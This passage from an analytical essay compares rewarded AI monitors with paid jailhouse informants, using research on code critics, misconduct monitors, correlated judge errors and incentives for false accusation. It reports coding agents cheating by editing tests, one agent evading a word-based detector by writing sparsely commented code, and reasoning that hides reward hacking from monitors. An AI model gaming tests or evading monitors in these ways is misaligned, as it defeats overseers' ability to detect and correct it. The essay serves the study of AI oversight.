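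None of these experiments directly tested how the promised reward affects false reports. A direct test would give one model the same cases, with known answers, while promising it credit for every report, credit only for correct reports, or no credit. Researchers would then compare how often the model reported innocent cases under each promise.

### Accusing oneself and accusing another

Even a clear result about self-reports might not apply to a monitor, which accuses another model. A self-reporting model can see its own instructions and reasoning, but a monitor may see only part of the other model's record, as in Claude Code. Because the monitor has to infer more, it can make more honest mistakes. Training a model to disclose what it already knows would not correct them.

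A developer could retrain or withdraw a model that admits to being misaligned, while a false flag harms the model it accuses. If models respond to these consequences, a reward might produce more false accusations of others than false confessions. But several models inflated another agent's scores to save it from shutdown, and a monitor similarly reluctant to harm other models might need a larger reward before it accused one.

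The self-reporting models described serious misconduct as minor. A rewarded monitor might instead make another model's conduct look worse than it was, much as people in the staged computer crash stopped adding excuses for someone they had an incentive to accuse. An experiment on self-reports cannot test this possibility.

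## AI monitors and critics trained to find faults

A model trained to find faults keeps the habits it learned even after the reward is gone. It can make a threshold error, where it flags something real that is too weak to justify an accusation, or a fabrication, where it makes up evidence or accuses without any grounds. Requiring a stronger case before a flag counts will reduce threshold errors but may do little about fabrication, because invented evidence can look strong. A model can also misread real evidence, and an outsider may be unable to tell this from fabrication.

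### OpenAI's critic for computer code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, one of the first critics of this kind. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that helped people check ChatGPT's programming answers. It read a question and the code written in answer to it, then quoted passages from the code and commented on what was wrong with each.

To train it, the researchers needed code with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to run an existing critic on the altered code and make sure it missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

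The same contractors then ranked, by overall quality, three critiques written by models and a fourth made from their own bug descriptions. They were told to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise and did not quibble. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's training reward. CriticGPT was therefore rewarded for writing critiques that people would prefer, not for each bug it reported.

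Training critics on human rankings only works if the rankers can tell a good critique from a bad one. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to check obscure claims, which was one reason they planted bugs in the code. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse. But the description covered only the planted bug, so if a critique listed another, the contractor had to work out whether it was real.

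Contractors also rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it contained at least one "fake problem", and separately on whether it contained a nitpick. In one example, CriticGPT warned that an encryption program failed to verify its messages and used a library name that could clash with an older library's. The code it quoted was real, but according to McAleese and colleagues, at least one of its comments on that code was wrong. The ratings do not show whether CriticGPT misread the program or made up a fault to fill out its critique.

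### Finding more bugs and inventing more

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs and nitpicks much more often than they did, but less often than ChatGPT did when asked for a critique. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, the rate of nonexistent bugs and nitpicks was between the rates for contractors alone and CriticGPT alone.

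Training for human approval had thus made the critic more careful. OpenAI then added something close to a payment per accusation. For each answer, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + *k* × number of passages criticized,

where *k* is an adjustable amount per passage. The researchers tried four values of *k*, which produced critiques with about two, three, four and five criticized passages on average. As *k* rose, the chosen critiques covered more of the serious problems but contained more spurious claims.

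Part of this trade-off arises because a longer list is more likely to include any particular bug and also a false one. The reward per bug affected only which critique the system chose, not CriticGPT's parameters, so the result does not show what a critic would learn from being rewarded per bug. It looks more like a threshold effect than fabrication, because a higher *k* let through claims that the critic was already producing.

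McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a reviewer who had read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. The critic had found serious faults that people had missed, though three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating. Some of the increase may have come from the accusation itself swaying reviewers. A comparison with deliberately false critiques could have tested this.

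Critics were less useful on hard competition problems, where tests established which solutions worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution, each with a critique, and had to choose the working one. An early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices.

### Later code reviewers

OpenAI's next reviewer gave up some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximized

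P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 27% chance of being correct. If false alarms wasted no time beyond the checking, the threshold would fall to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the threshold depends on the time a false accusation wastes. The threshold cannot prevent fabrication unless somebody can estimate the chance that a comment is correct.

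Much of the improvement came from giving the reviewer more context. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of code, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. Access to the whole codebase and the ability to run the code helped it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of automated code review, similarly traced most false alarms to a poor understanding of the context and each project's conventions. These are mostly honest mistakes, which lowering the reward for accusations would not fix.

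OpenAI uses a different standard for the automated checks that score its models during training. Trębacz and colleagues accept that these checks will be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more in training than avoiding false alarms. They warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy these checks may become overly cautious.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This only approximates the reviewer's precision, since a programmer can accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The figure was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for code written by people. Codex and the reviewer used the same underlying model, so a much lower figure for Codex might have been a sign of leniency towards the model's own work.

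Even recent AI code reviewers make many comments that match no known problem. In tests reported in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23% to 29% of the known problems, but only 7% or 8% of its comments matched one. With Claude Opus 4.8, it found 13%, and 16% of its comments matched. The OpenCodeReview system found 12% to 20%, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched. Some unmatched comments may describe real but unlisted problems, so the true share of correct comments could be higher.

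OpenCodeReview had higher precision because it used a separate step to delete only the comments that the changed code directly contradicted. Such a step can remove accusations based on invented or misread evidence without requiring every accusation to be more certain.

### When most training cases are guilty

Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can fail to prevent over-accusation if most of the training cases are guilty. *Critique to Verify* (2025) used a reward to train a model to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the model learned to game the reward. The simplest way to do this would be to call every solution wrong, an extreme threshold error that requires no evidence but would be right three times out of four. The problem disappeared when the training data had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.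 CriticGPT was also trained mostly on code with planted bugs, although its reward depended on the quality of the whole critique.

Training a model to criticize does not always make it find too many faults. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model learned to criticize its own reasoning as it worked. It marked 23% of the steps as wrong, and the researchers estimated that about 19% were. The similar totals rule out constant fault-finding, but they do not show that the model marked the right steps.

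Another approach is to reward criticism for its results. *ProCrit* (2026) trained a critic for a system that detects sarcasm, and the critic earned part of its reward only when a second model gave a better answer after reading the criticism.

### Misses and false alarms in 22 monitors

Bugs are usually honest mistakes, whereas a monitor has to recognize misconduct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair answered the same kind of request, but one contained misconduct and the other was harmless. The misconduct included writing unsafe code, being swayed by a misleading hint, and exploiting loopholes in the grading, such as by making up academic references that nobody would check. Most of the models were fairly cheap to run, so the results do not describe the best models of late 2026.

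Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. The models that missed the least tended to raise the most false alarms.

| Model | Rank for fewest misses (of 22) | Rank for fewest false alarms (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 1 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 11 | 3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19 | 1 |

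On average, monitors with a miss rate 10 percentage points lower had a false alarm rate about 4 points higher. The relationship was loose (a correlation of −0.54), and differences in miss rate accounted for only about 29% of the variation in false alarms. So a monitor's accuracy depends on its ability to recognize misconduct as well as its willingness to accuse. The small DeepSeek model, for example, had high rates of both misses and false alarms.

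Monitors that had to give evidence missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms about them. In one version of the test, Yang and colleagues had the monitors answer only yes or no. In another, they asked the monitors to name the misconduct, rate its severity and quote the exact words that proved it, and told them to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to quote something led the monitors to read too much into text that was easy to quote. If so, these were threshold errors, in which the monitors quoted real text that was too weak to support the accusation. The error rates do not show whether every quotation was accurate.

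### What fine-tuning a monitor changed

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 labelled examples. The training set contained unsafe responses and answers swayed by hints, but no exploited loopholes, so the loophole cases tested whether the monitor could recognize a kind of misconduct it had not been trained on. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

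| Training examples | Unsafe code | Unsafe answers | Loopholes exploited in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 17% / 51% | 49% / 35% |
| Unsafe code only | 0% / 3% | 27% / 39% | 86% / 6% |
| Answers to questions, swayed by hints | 21% / 67% | 2% / 93% | 7% / 89% |
| All types in the training set | 0% / 2% | 12% / 17% | 70% / 7% |

The monitor trained on unsafe code detected unsafe code almost perfectly but missed 86% of the exploited loopholes. The monitor trained on answers swayed by hints caught 98% of unsafe answers but also flagged 93% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore only about 1.05, so a flag was almost no evidence that an answer was unsafe. This might be due to an imbalance in the training examples, which did not have to come in matched pairs as the test cases did, but Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

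The monitor trained on everything is harder to assess. It missed 70% of the exploited loopholes, up from 49% before training, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure to generalize. But its false alarm rate on the same task fell from 35% to 7%. It accused less often, and its accusations were stronger evidence of misconduct, because it was about four times as likely to flag a case with misconduct as one without, up from about one and a half times before training.

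These are mainly changes in the threshold for flagging. The training also used labelled examples and gave no reward per flag, which shows that a monitor can learn to accuse almost everyone without such a reward.

### A monitor learns what its labels count as misconduct

Training can also teach a monitor to overlook misconduct. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that could cheat by editing the tests that checked its work. The cheating sometimes failed. For example, the agent might delete one test and still fail another.

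The researchers labelled the same records in two ways. One label marked every attempt to cheat, and the other marked only successful attempts, in which the code passed the tests the agent could see but failed hidden ones. They then trained seven detectors on each label. Some detectors used the finished code, while others used the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

Each detector's score is how often it ranked a case of cheating above a case without it on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors trained on all attempts scored between 0.95 and 0.998 at recognizing attempts. Detectors trained only on successes scored between 0.74 and 0.99 at recognizing successes, but between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognizing attempts. Most of these scored below 0.5 on attempts, so they ranked attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work more often than not.

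Much of this is due to the training data. Where the agent could edit the tests, it tried to cheat in 11,003 of the training records but succeeded in only 294, so the second label marked about 97% of these attempts as innocent in the data used to train the detectors. The gap between attempts and successes was much smaller when the agent could not edit the tests and cheated in other ways, such as hard-coding the expected answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that success is an unreliable substitute for the behaviour itself, but not that it always fails.

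The HackTrace results show that labels caused detectors to miss cases. The detectors produced only a score, so they could not fabricate evidence. A monitor rewarded only when a reviewer acted on its flag could also miss cases, but this is an inference, since HackTrace did not involve reviewers.

Developers can also use a detector's score to penalize the agent it watches during training, but the agent may then learn to avoid detection. When Jiang and colleagues penalized an agent using a simple detector based on the words in its code, the agent began to cheat in code with few comments. The detector then missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. A detector based on the agent's internal activity, which was not used in the training, still flagged 96% of them.

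### Flags on correctly trained models

Changing the monitored model can also produce false alarms. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on the same tasks. They rewarded one model for doing what the instructions asked and the other for something else, such as exceeding a word limit. A monitor read each model's written reasoning, but not its final answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

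At first the monitor caught only 18% of the cases in which a wrongly rewarded model cheated. The models' reasoning often discussed the instructions as if they meant to follow them, and the answers then broke them. Yan and Hewitt tried to make the reasoning more revealing, in four steps:

1. They collected a model's answers during training, with the reward for each.
2. Another model read these and wrote eight guesses about what the reward favoured.
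3. They kept the guess that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt.
4. They trained the model again from the start, with this description in the prompt for half of its attempts, but adjusted its parameters as if the description had not been there. The model thus learned to state the description in its reasoning unprompted.

The monitor then caught 85% of the cheating. But it also flagged more of the correctly trained models, most of all on a task where a model was told to judge two responses fairly and divide a preference score between them. Yan and Hewitt had chosen pairs that people liked equally, so they rewarded the correctly trained model for an equal split. The description that model learned to repeat therefore recommended a tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor treated this as a departure from fair judging.

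Yan and Hewitt count these flags as false positives, but the monitor had reasonable grounds for them. A judge who declares every contest a tie without considering quality is not judging fairly, even if a tie happens to be right each time. The monitor relied on clear evidence that was actually in the model's reasoning, although training had put the words there. This is closer to a suspect repeating a confession that the police wrote for him than to an informant making one up.

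Some other apparent false alarms came from the labels. In the coding task, the wrong reward went to solutions that passed some tests and failed others. If a model tried to write faulty code and failed every test, the result counted as honest under Yan and Hewitt's definition, so the monitor lost marks for correctly recognizing the attempt. HackTrace's detectors were trained on labels with a similar flaw.

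### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for each flag it raised against another model and then measured its false accusations. The closest research is on warnings between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 54 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheating when nobody objected, and 18 of 84 did after an honest agent posted a warning. In a second experiment, there were 61 cheats among 80 agents with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. One agent's accusation can evidently change what many others do. But these warnings were true, and the experiments did not test what agents would say if rewarded for warning.

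The missing experiment would resemble the direct test of promised credit for self-reports, except that monitors would receive rewards during training and would judge another model's transcripts. Researchers would train three copies of a monitor, rewarding one for every flag, one only for correct verdicts, and one for every flag that a reviewer upheld. They would use an untrained copy as a baseline. Every monitor would have to quote its evidence, and researchers would test all four on new transcripts, including a set in which misconduct was as rare as in ordinary office traffic.

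A monitor rewarded for every flag would earn the most by flagging everything. Rewarding only the flags that a reviewer upholds would be more informative, because the monitor would have to persuade the reviewer. But it could do that by either finding better evidence or inventing it, and a reviewer with little time might reward both. A jailhouse informant in Los Angeles was in much the same position, since he had to satisfy a detective who could not check what had been said in a cell. CriticGPT was trained in a similar way, but its reviewers knew of at least one real bug in most of the code.

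To separate threshold errors from fabrication, researchers could adjust the monitors to flag the same small share of innocent cases. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared monitors this way, setting each one's threshold to flag 2% of honest work before measuring how much cheating it caught. If a rewarded monitor then catches as many guilty cases as the untrained one, the reward mainly lowered its threshold, but if it catches fewer, the reward damaged its ability to tell guilt from innocence.

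Researchers would also have to check the evidence behind each remaining false flag. A quotation that does not appear in the transcript is invented, whatever the monitor's reason for including it. A real quotation with a false explanation is harder to classify. Researchers could show the same passage to the untrained copy and ask the rewarded monitor about it again in a new conversation, where its answer would not count as a flag. If both called the passage harmless, the reward probably produced the accusation. The researchers still would not know whether the monitor believed the accusation when it made it.

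## Whether the causes of false testimony are present in AI monitoring

Until someone runs the missing experiment, the record of human witnesses can help predict how a rewarded monitor would behave only if the causes of false testimony are also present in AI monitoring. Most of these causes change what an accuser gains, what the accuser loses if the accusation fails, or how likely a fact-finder is to expose a lie.

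### When a false accusation pays

Suppose that an accuser gains *R* if the fact-finder accepts an accusation, loses *C* if the fact-finder refutes it, and gets nothing for staying silent. The fact-finder refutes a false accusation with probability *v*. Someone who accuses a person he knows to be innocent can then expect to gain

(1 − *v*)*R* − *vC*,

which is more than zero whenever *v* is below *R*/(*R* + *C*).

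An accuser may also be unsure whether the other person is guilty. If the fact-finder always accepts true accusations and refutes false ones, the accuser gains on average by accusing whenever the chance of guilt is above *C*/(*R* + *C*).

| Penalty for a refuted accusation | A known lie pays if the fact-finder refutes | With perfect checking, accusing pays if the chance of guilt is |
|---|---|---|
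| None (*C* = 0) | fewer than 100% of lies | above 0% |
| Equal to the reward (*C* = *R*) | fewer than 50% | above 50% |
| Four times the reward (*C* = 4*R*) | fewer than 20% | above 80% |

Poor checking also makes a penalty less effective at deterring doubtful accusations. If the fact-finder accepts every true accusation but refutes only a share *v* of false ones, an accuser facing a reward *R* and a penalty *C* gains on average by accusing when the chance of guilt is above 1 − *R*/(*v*(*R* + *C*)). With a penalty of four times the reward, this threshold is 80% if the fact-finder refutes every false accusation, 60% if it misses half of them, and 20% if it misses three-quarters.

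The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 80% confident, then giving one point for a correct answer and deducting four for a mistake. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing was always the best policy on those nine.

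A heavy penalty can also silence honest accusers. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) uses a similar model for employees who report their companies, but in it courts sometimes reject true reports by mistake. If the penalty is four times the reward, an employee who knows that the company is guilty should say nothing when courts reject more than 20% of true reports. If courts reject less than half of true reports and accept less than half of false ones, a penalty equal to the reward deters false reports without deterring true ones, provided that the company cannot retaliate.

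### A reward that depends on accusing

Prosecutors don't need rewards to make someone testify. As Robertson and Winkelman explain, they can summon a witness, have him jailed if he refuses to speak, and pay to protect him from reprisals. If he invokes his right not to incriminate himself, they can grant "use immunity", which stops them from using his words against him but still lets them prosecute him with other evidence. A rational prosecutor would add leniency or cash only if the witness would otherwise say something unhelpful. The reward therefore mainly changes what the witness says, which may turn a lie into the truth or the truth into a lie. Natapoff's *Beyond Unreliable* (2006) describes the result as a system that punishes informants for silence and rewards them for incriminating information, even when it is inaccurate.

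An AI monitor is rewarded for accusing only if a developer sets up such a reward. Without one, the monitor loses nothing by not accusing. A developer has even less need than a prosecutor to reward accusations, because a monitor already gives a verdict on every transcript it receives. A reward that depended only on flagging would mostly change verdicts from innocent to guilty. The case for a reward is stronger for agents that notice misconduct while doing another job, since they often don't report it.

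Paying for accusations does not always produce many false ones. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, false reports have not been a major problem for several American reward programmes. They cite a study in which employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds in industries where rewards were available, compared with 14% in other industries. The agencies that run these programmes have an interest in calling them a success. But it is plausible that few employees lie, because they report under penalty of perjury, the regulator pays only after a successful case, and the company's own records may contradict a false report. A prisoner who reports a conversation in a cell rarely faces such a check.

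### Facts that are hard to check and details that convince

A jailhouse informant's story is hard to refute because usually nobody else heard the conversation. Natapoff notes that an informant's word may be all the government has. She quotes a prosecutor who complained that drug agents often did little to follow up a cooperating witness's information, so that "you have no clue if what he says is true". Robertson and Winkelman add that a witness is worth more to a prosecutor who knows less. The reward is therefore likely to be largest when a lie is hardest to expose.

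The difficulty of checking an accusation is a much weaker cause in AI monitoring, because other people can read the transcript that the accusation is about. If a monitor invents a quotation, a simple text search will reveal it. But this only helps if someone checks. Natapoff describes a scandal in Texas in which police officers and informants framed dozens of people with fake drugs made of gypsum, a mineral used in plasterboard. A laboratory can tell gypsum from a drug, yet many of the suspects pleaded guilty or were deported before the scandal came to light. Similarly, a false flag can survive if reviewers are too busy to open the transcript. Some detectors also rely on numbers that a model computes internally, which a reviewer cannot interpret just by reading them.

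A monitor can, if anything, obtain convincing details more easily than a jailhouse informant can. The developer gives it all or part of the agent's record, so it can include accurate names, times and commands in any accusation.

However, these details should carry less weight when they come from a monitor. Los Angeles detectives believed informants who knew facts about a crime because they assumed the facts came from the defendant. Accurate details in a flag show only that the monitor read the transcript, so a reviewer who trusts a flag because it is specific would make much the same mistake.

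Training could make this mistake more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding a model for length and confidence rather than accuracy pushes it towards detailed fabrications. The argument is about language models in general, so applying it to monitors is an inference.

### What the payer wants and what a lie costs

Natapoff argues that police and prosecutors become invested in their informants' stories and may lose the objectivity they need to recognize a lie. Prosecutors called this "falling in love with your rat". One prosecutor she quotes described spending time with a cooperating witness, getting to know his family and coming to like him. The prosecutor said the danger was believing that the case didn't need much investigation.

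AI developers usually have a reason to want fewer accusations. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitoring for agents with hidden goals, set a limit on the false alarm rate and looked for the monitor that caught the most misconduct within that limit, explaining that human time is "limited and valuable". False flags waste the time of a company's own employees, whereas a prosecutor does not bear the punishment for a wrongful conviction. A company might even prefer a monitor that misses misconduct if a flag could delay a product. A firm that sells monitoring, however, might want many flags to show its customers. These are guesses about motives, and nobody appears to have measured their effect on monitors.

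A witness who lies in court risks prosecution for perjury, but the risk is small. *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (Cooter and Emons, 2000) reports that American federal prosecutors brought 87 perjury cases in 1997, out of nearly 50,000 criminal cases. Perjury is hard to prove because the statement must be literally false, not just misleading, and the witness must not have believed it. Robertson and Winkelman cite a 1997 article that found only one reported case of an informer prosecuted for perjury after testifying for the government. That count evidently missed the two Los Angeles informants, but it still suggests such prosecutions were very rare. When an informer lies for the government, the prosecutors who would have to bring the charge work for the side the lie helped.

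Cooter and Emons calculate that, to deter a lie, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from it. Suppose a false story saves a prisoner ten years, and he has a 1% chance of being caught and losing that benefit. In the payoff model, the penalty would have to be 990 extra years to cancel the expected gain from lying.

A developer can penalize a monitor much more easily than a court can penalize a witness. During training, the developer can deduct points for every flag that turns out to be wrong, without proving that the monitor lied. Cooter and Emons recommend a similar rule for witnesses. But a developer can deduct points only for errors that someone discovers, so weak checking causes the same problem as in court. After training, a false flag doesn't change the monitor's parameters unless the developer trains it again. The penalty a monitor faces for lying therefore depends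 on how the developer trained it and how well the grader could check its flags.

### Many potential accusers

A prosecutor who can approach many potential witnesses will probably find one who will lie, even if most are honest. If each of Robertson and Winkelman's 12 prisoners has a 20% chance of lying, the chance that at least one lies is 93%.

Ten monitors that read the same innocent transcript, each with a 2% false alarm rate, have a smaller but still substantial chance of producing at least one false flag:

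1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> = 18%.

Both calculations assume that the accusers make errors independently of one another. The result is most misleading when the fact-finder never learns how many others had nothing to report. A jury may hear only from the prisoner who agreed to testify, but a developer at least knows how many monitors read the transcript.

Copies of one model are not independent, because whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. If the copies always give identical answers, ten of them are no more likely than one to raise a false flag. But when one copy does raise a false flag, the other nine do too, and a reviewer who thinks they are independent will be almost certain that the flag is correct.

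Most sets of copies would fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Suppose that 1% of innocent transcripts contain something that misleads every copy, and that each copy also flags about 1% of innocent transcripts at random. Each copy still has a false alarm rate of about 2%, with these results for ten copies:

| How the ten monitors err | At least one flags an innocent transcript | All ten flag it |
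|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | practically never |
| Half of their false alarms are shared | about 10% | about 1% |
| Identically | 2% | 2% |

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how one sentence related to another, such as whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Kohli converted the models' shared errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

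effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number was about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators did better on the same measure, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

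More capable models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers also trained two versions of one smaller model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The correlation between the two versions' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Exact copies would presumably share even more errors. Panels that combined leading models with weaker ones provided more independent evidence, but a panel of only the three leading models was more accurate.

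These experiments were about judging language and answers, so they apply to monitors only by analogy. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested monitoring directly. They had three small models from different companies rate how suspicious an agent's behaviour was, from 0 to 10. None of the 450 ratings the models gave to 25 harmless records was above 5. Eleven ratings were 5, and 10 of those came from the same model. The monitors were not rewarded for flagging, so the result gives no sign that unrewarded monitors accuse innocent agents. Suspicion was also uneven across the models, and several copies of the one that gave most of the 5s could have looked like several witnesses.

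Letting copies of a model discuss a case may not help either. In the same researchers' tests on estimating quantities and reviewing scientific papers, groups of different models improved after discussion, but groups of copies did not. Copies can also make matching errors without communicating, whereas the Los Angeles informants had to work together to make their false stories match.

### Reasons to reject the analogy

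The most important difference may be that anyone with access can reread a log, while nobody can replay an unrecorded conversation in a cell. The law also seems to treat physical evidence differently from testimony. Levmore and Porat (2012), in *Asymmetries and Incentives in Plea Bargaining and Evidence Production*, note that legal rules severely restrict payments to witnesses but often let the government reward them with leniency, and that this asymmetry seems to disappear for physical evidence. One possible reason is that a court can examine a weapon or a document for itself, even if someone was paid to produce it, and a log is more like a document than a witness's memory.

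In the payoff model, if a lie has only a 1% chance of exposure, the penalty has to be 99 times the reward to make lying unprofitable. At a 99% chance, a penalty of about 1% of the reward is enough. On this view, the false confessions in Los Angeles are evidence about accusations that nobody can check, but provide little evidence about accusations that come with a complete record.

A developer can also measure a monitor's accuracy before relying on it, by testing it on thousands of cases where the right answer is known. If the monitor raises no false alarms in 3,000 innocent cases, its false alarm rate on similar cases is probably below 0.1%. Cross-examining an informant can't give a court a comparable estimate. The court may not learn that he lied until a DNA test decades later, and in most cases it never finds out.

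Finally, a monitor has no prison term to escape. Leslie White could exchange a false confession for time outside jail, and a prisoner facing decades in prison may be desperate enough to say anything. There is little evidence that a promised reward matters to a model the way freedom matters to a prisoner. Without a motive to lie, a monitor may resemble an informant only metaphorically.

### Replies to these objections

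The record shows whether an agent issued a command, but not always whether the command was misconduct. That may depend on what the agent was trying to do, what its user had allowed, or what is normal in the project. The accusations about clean water and tied scores were based on real evidence, so a text search could not have refuted them.

Such disputes may become harder to settle. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point to a trend towards AI systems whose work even experts will struggle to evaluate. A company could ask a second model to reread the log, but that model may misunderstand it in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If this also holds for accusations,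 a reviewer model would be most likely to accept a false flag from a closely related monitor.

Being able to test a monitor is an advantage, but the results apply only to cases like those in the test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that models often make errors on prompts that differ substantially from their training data. Testing a monitor on three thousand easy innocent cases would show little about how it behaves on an unfamiliar project, where legitimate work may look strange. Half of the records that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used contained sabotage, while misconduct in ordinary office traffic is presumably rare. A developer who trains the monitor further has to test it again, because its threshold for flagging may have changed.

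An AI monitor faces no prison term. This matters if it is offered an incentive, but much less if it is trained with rewards, because training can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no motive. Under training, the inequalities in the payoff model describe which behaviour will be reinforced, rather than what the monitor has decided is worth the risk.

Direct evidence of this kind of selection exists outside monitoring. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding models for correct answers without penalizing guesses often made them give more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. It also made their confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Adding a score for how well the models' stated confidence matched their results improved both their accuracy and their confidence estimates.

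Training could teach a monitor to make the false accusations that are hardest to check. Suppose the monitor gains one point for each flag the grader accepts and loses one for each flag the grader finds to be false, and that the grader catches 90% of invented quotations but only 10% of false claims about an agent's intentions. On average, the monitor would lose points by inventing quotations and gain points by making false claims about intentions. If it sometimes made both kinds of error, training would tend to make its quotations more accurate and its claims about intentions less accurate. A reviewer who checked only the quotations would conclude that the monitor had become more reliable.

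## Safeguards that help the fact-finder judge an accusation

Most courtroom safeguards leave the witness's reward in place and try to help the fact-finder recognize a false accusation. In the payoff model, these safeguards discourage lying only if they raise *v*, the chance that the fact-finder refutes a lie. A safeguard can fail if the fact-finder ignores it or if it makes him doubt honest and dishonest accusers equally.

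### Disclosure of deals and correction of lies

American prosecutors must tell the defence about any promise they make to a witness. The rule comes from *Giglio v. United States* (1972), which Mecikalski and colleagues summarize. A bank teller, Robert Taliento, had helped Giglio forge money orders and then testified against him. Under cross-examination, Taliento denied receiving anything in return, but the prosecutor who took the case to the grand jury had promised him leniency. The trial prosecutor did not know about the promise. The Supreme Court still granted Giglio a new trial, because the case had relied heavily on Taliento and the jury was entitled to know about the promise.

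Prosecutors must also correct testimony they know is false, even if it has nothing to do with a benefit to the witness. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed had beaten a motel owner to death, and he testified that the motel's manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him money to do it. Sneed avoided a possible death sentence in exchange for his testimony, and the jury knew about that deal. But he also testified that he had never seen a psychiatrist, although a jail psychiatrist had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and prescribed lithium. The Court found that prosecutors knew this and let the false answer stand. It ordered a new trial because Sneed was the only direct witness to Glossip's guilt, and jurors might have doubted him if they had learned that he was lying to them under oath.

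A prosecutor can leave a deal vague so that there is no formal deal to disclose. Covey quotes a Florida prosecutor's note of a conversation with an informant's lawyer. The prosecutor had assured him that the sentencing judge would hear about his client's cooperation, and added, "Will make no formal deal on the record prior to trial." She later denied that this was an undisclosed deal.

When a hidden benefit comes to light, the defendant usually gets a new trial only if there is a reasonable probability that the jury would have decided differently. In *The Psychology of a Favor*, Gershowitz (2026) reviewed nearly fifty cases in which prosecutors had failed to disclose payments to witnesses, ranging from a $50 gift card to more than $60,000. In nearly 80% of them, the courts found the payment too unimportant to matter. Some of these decisions were reasonable, such as when the witness had played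 only a minor part in the trial. But judges often asked only whether the witness had lied outright, and ignored the possibility that gratitude had slanted the testimony. Gershowitz proposes an automatic new trial whenever the government hides a payment. He did not study undisclosed sentence reductions, which courts may take more seriously.

### Whether jurors discount a rewarded witness

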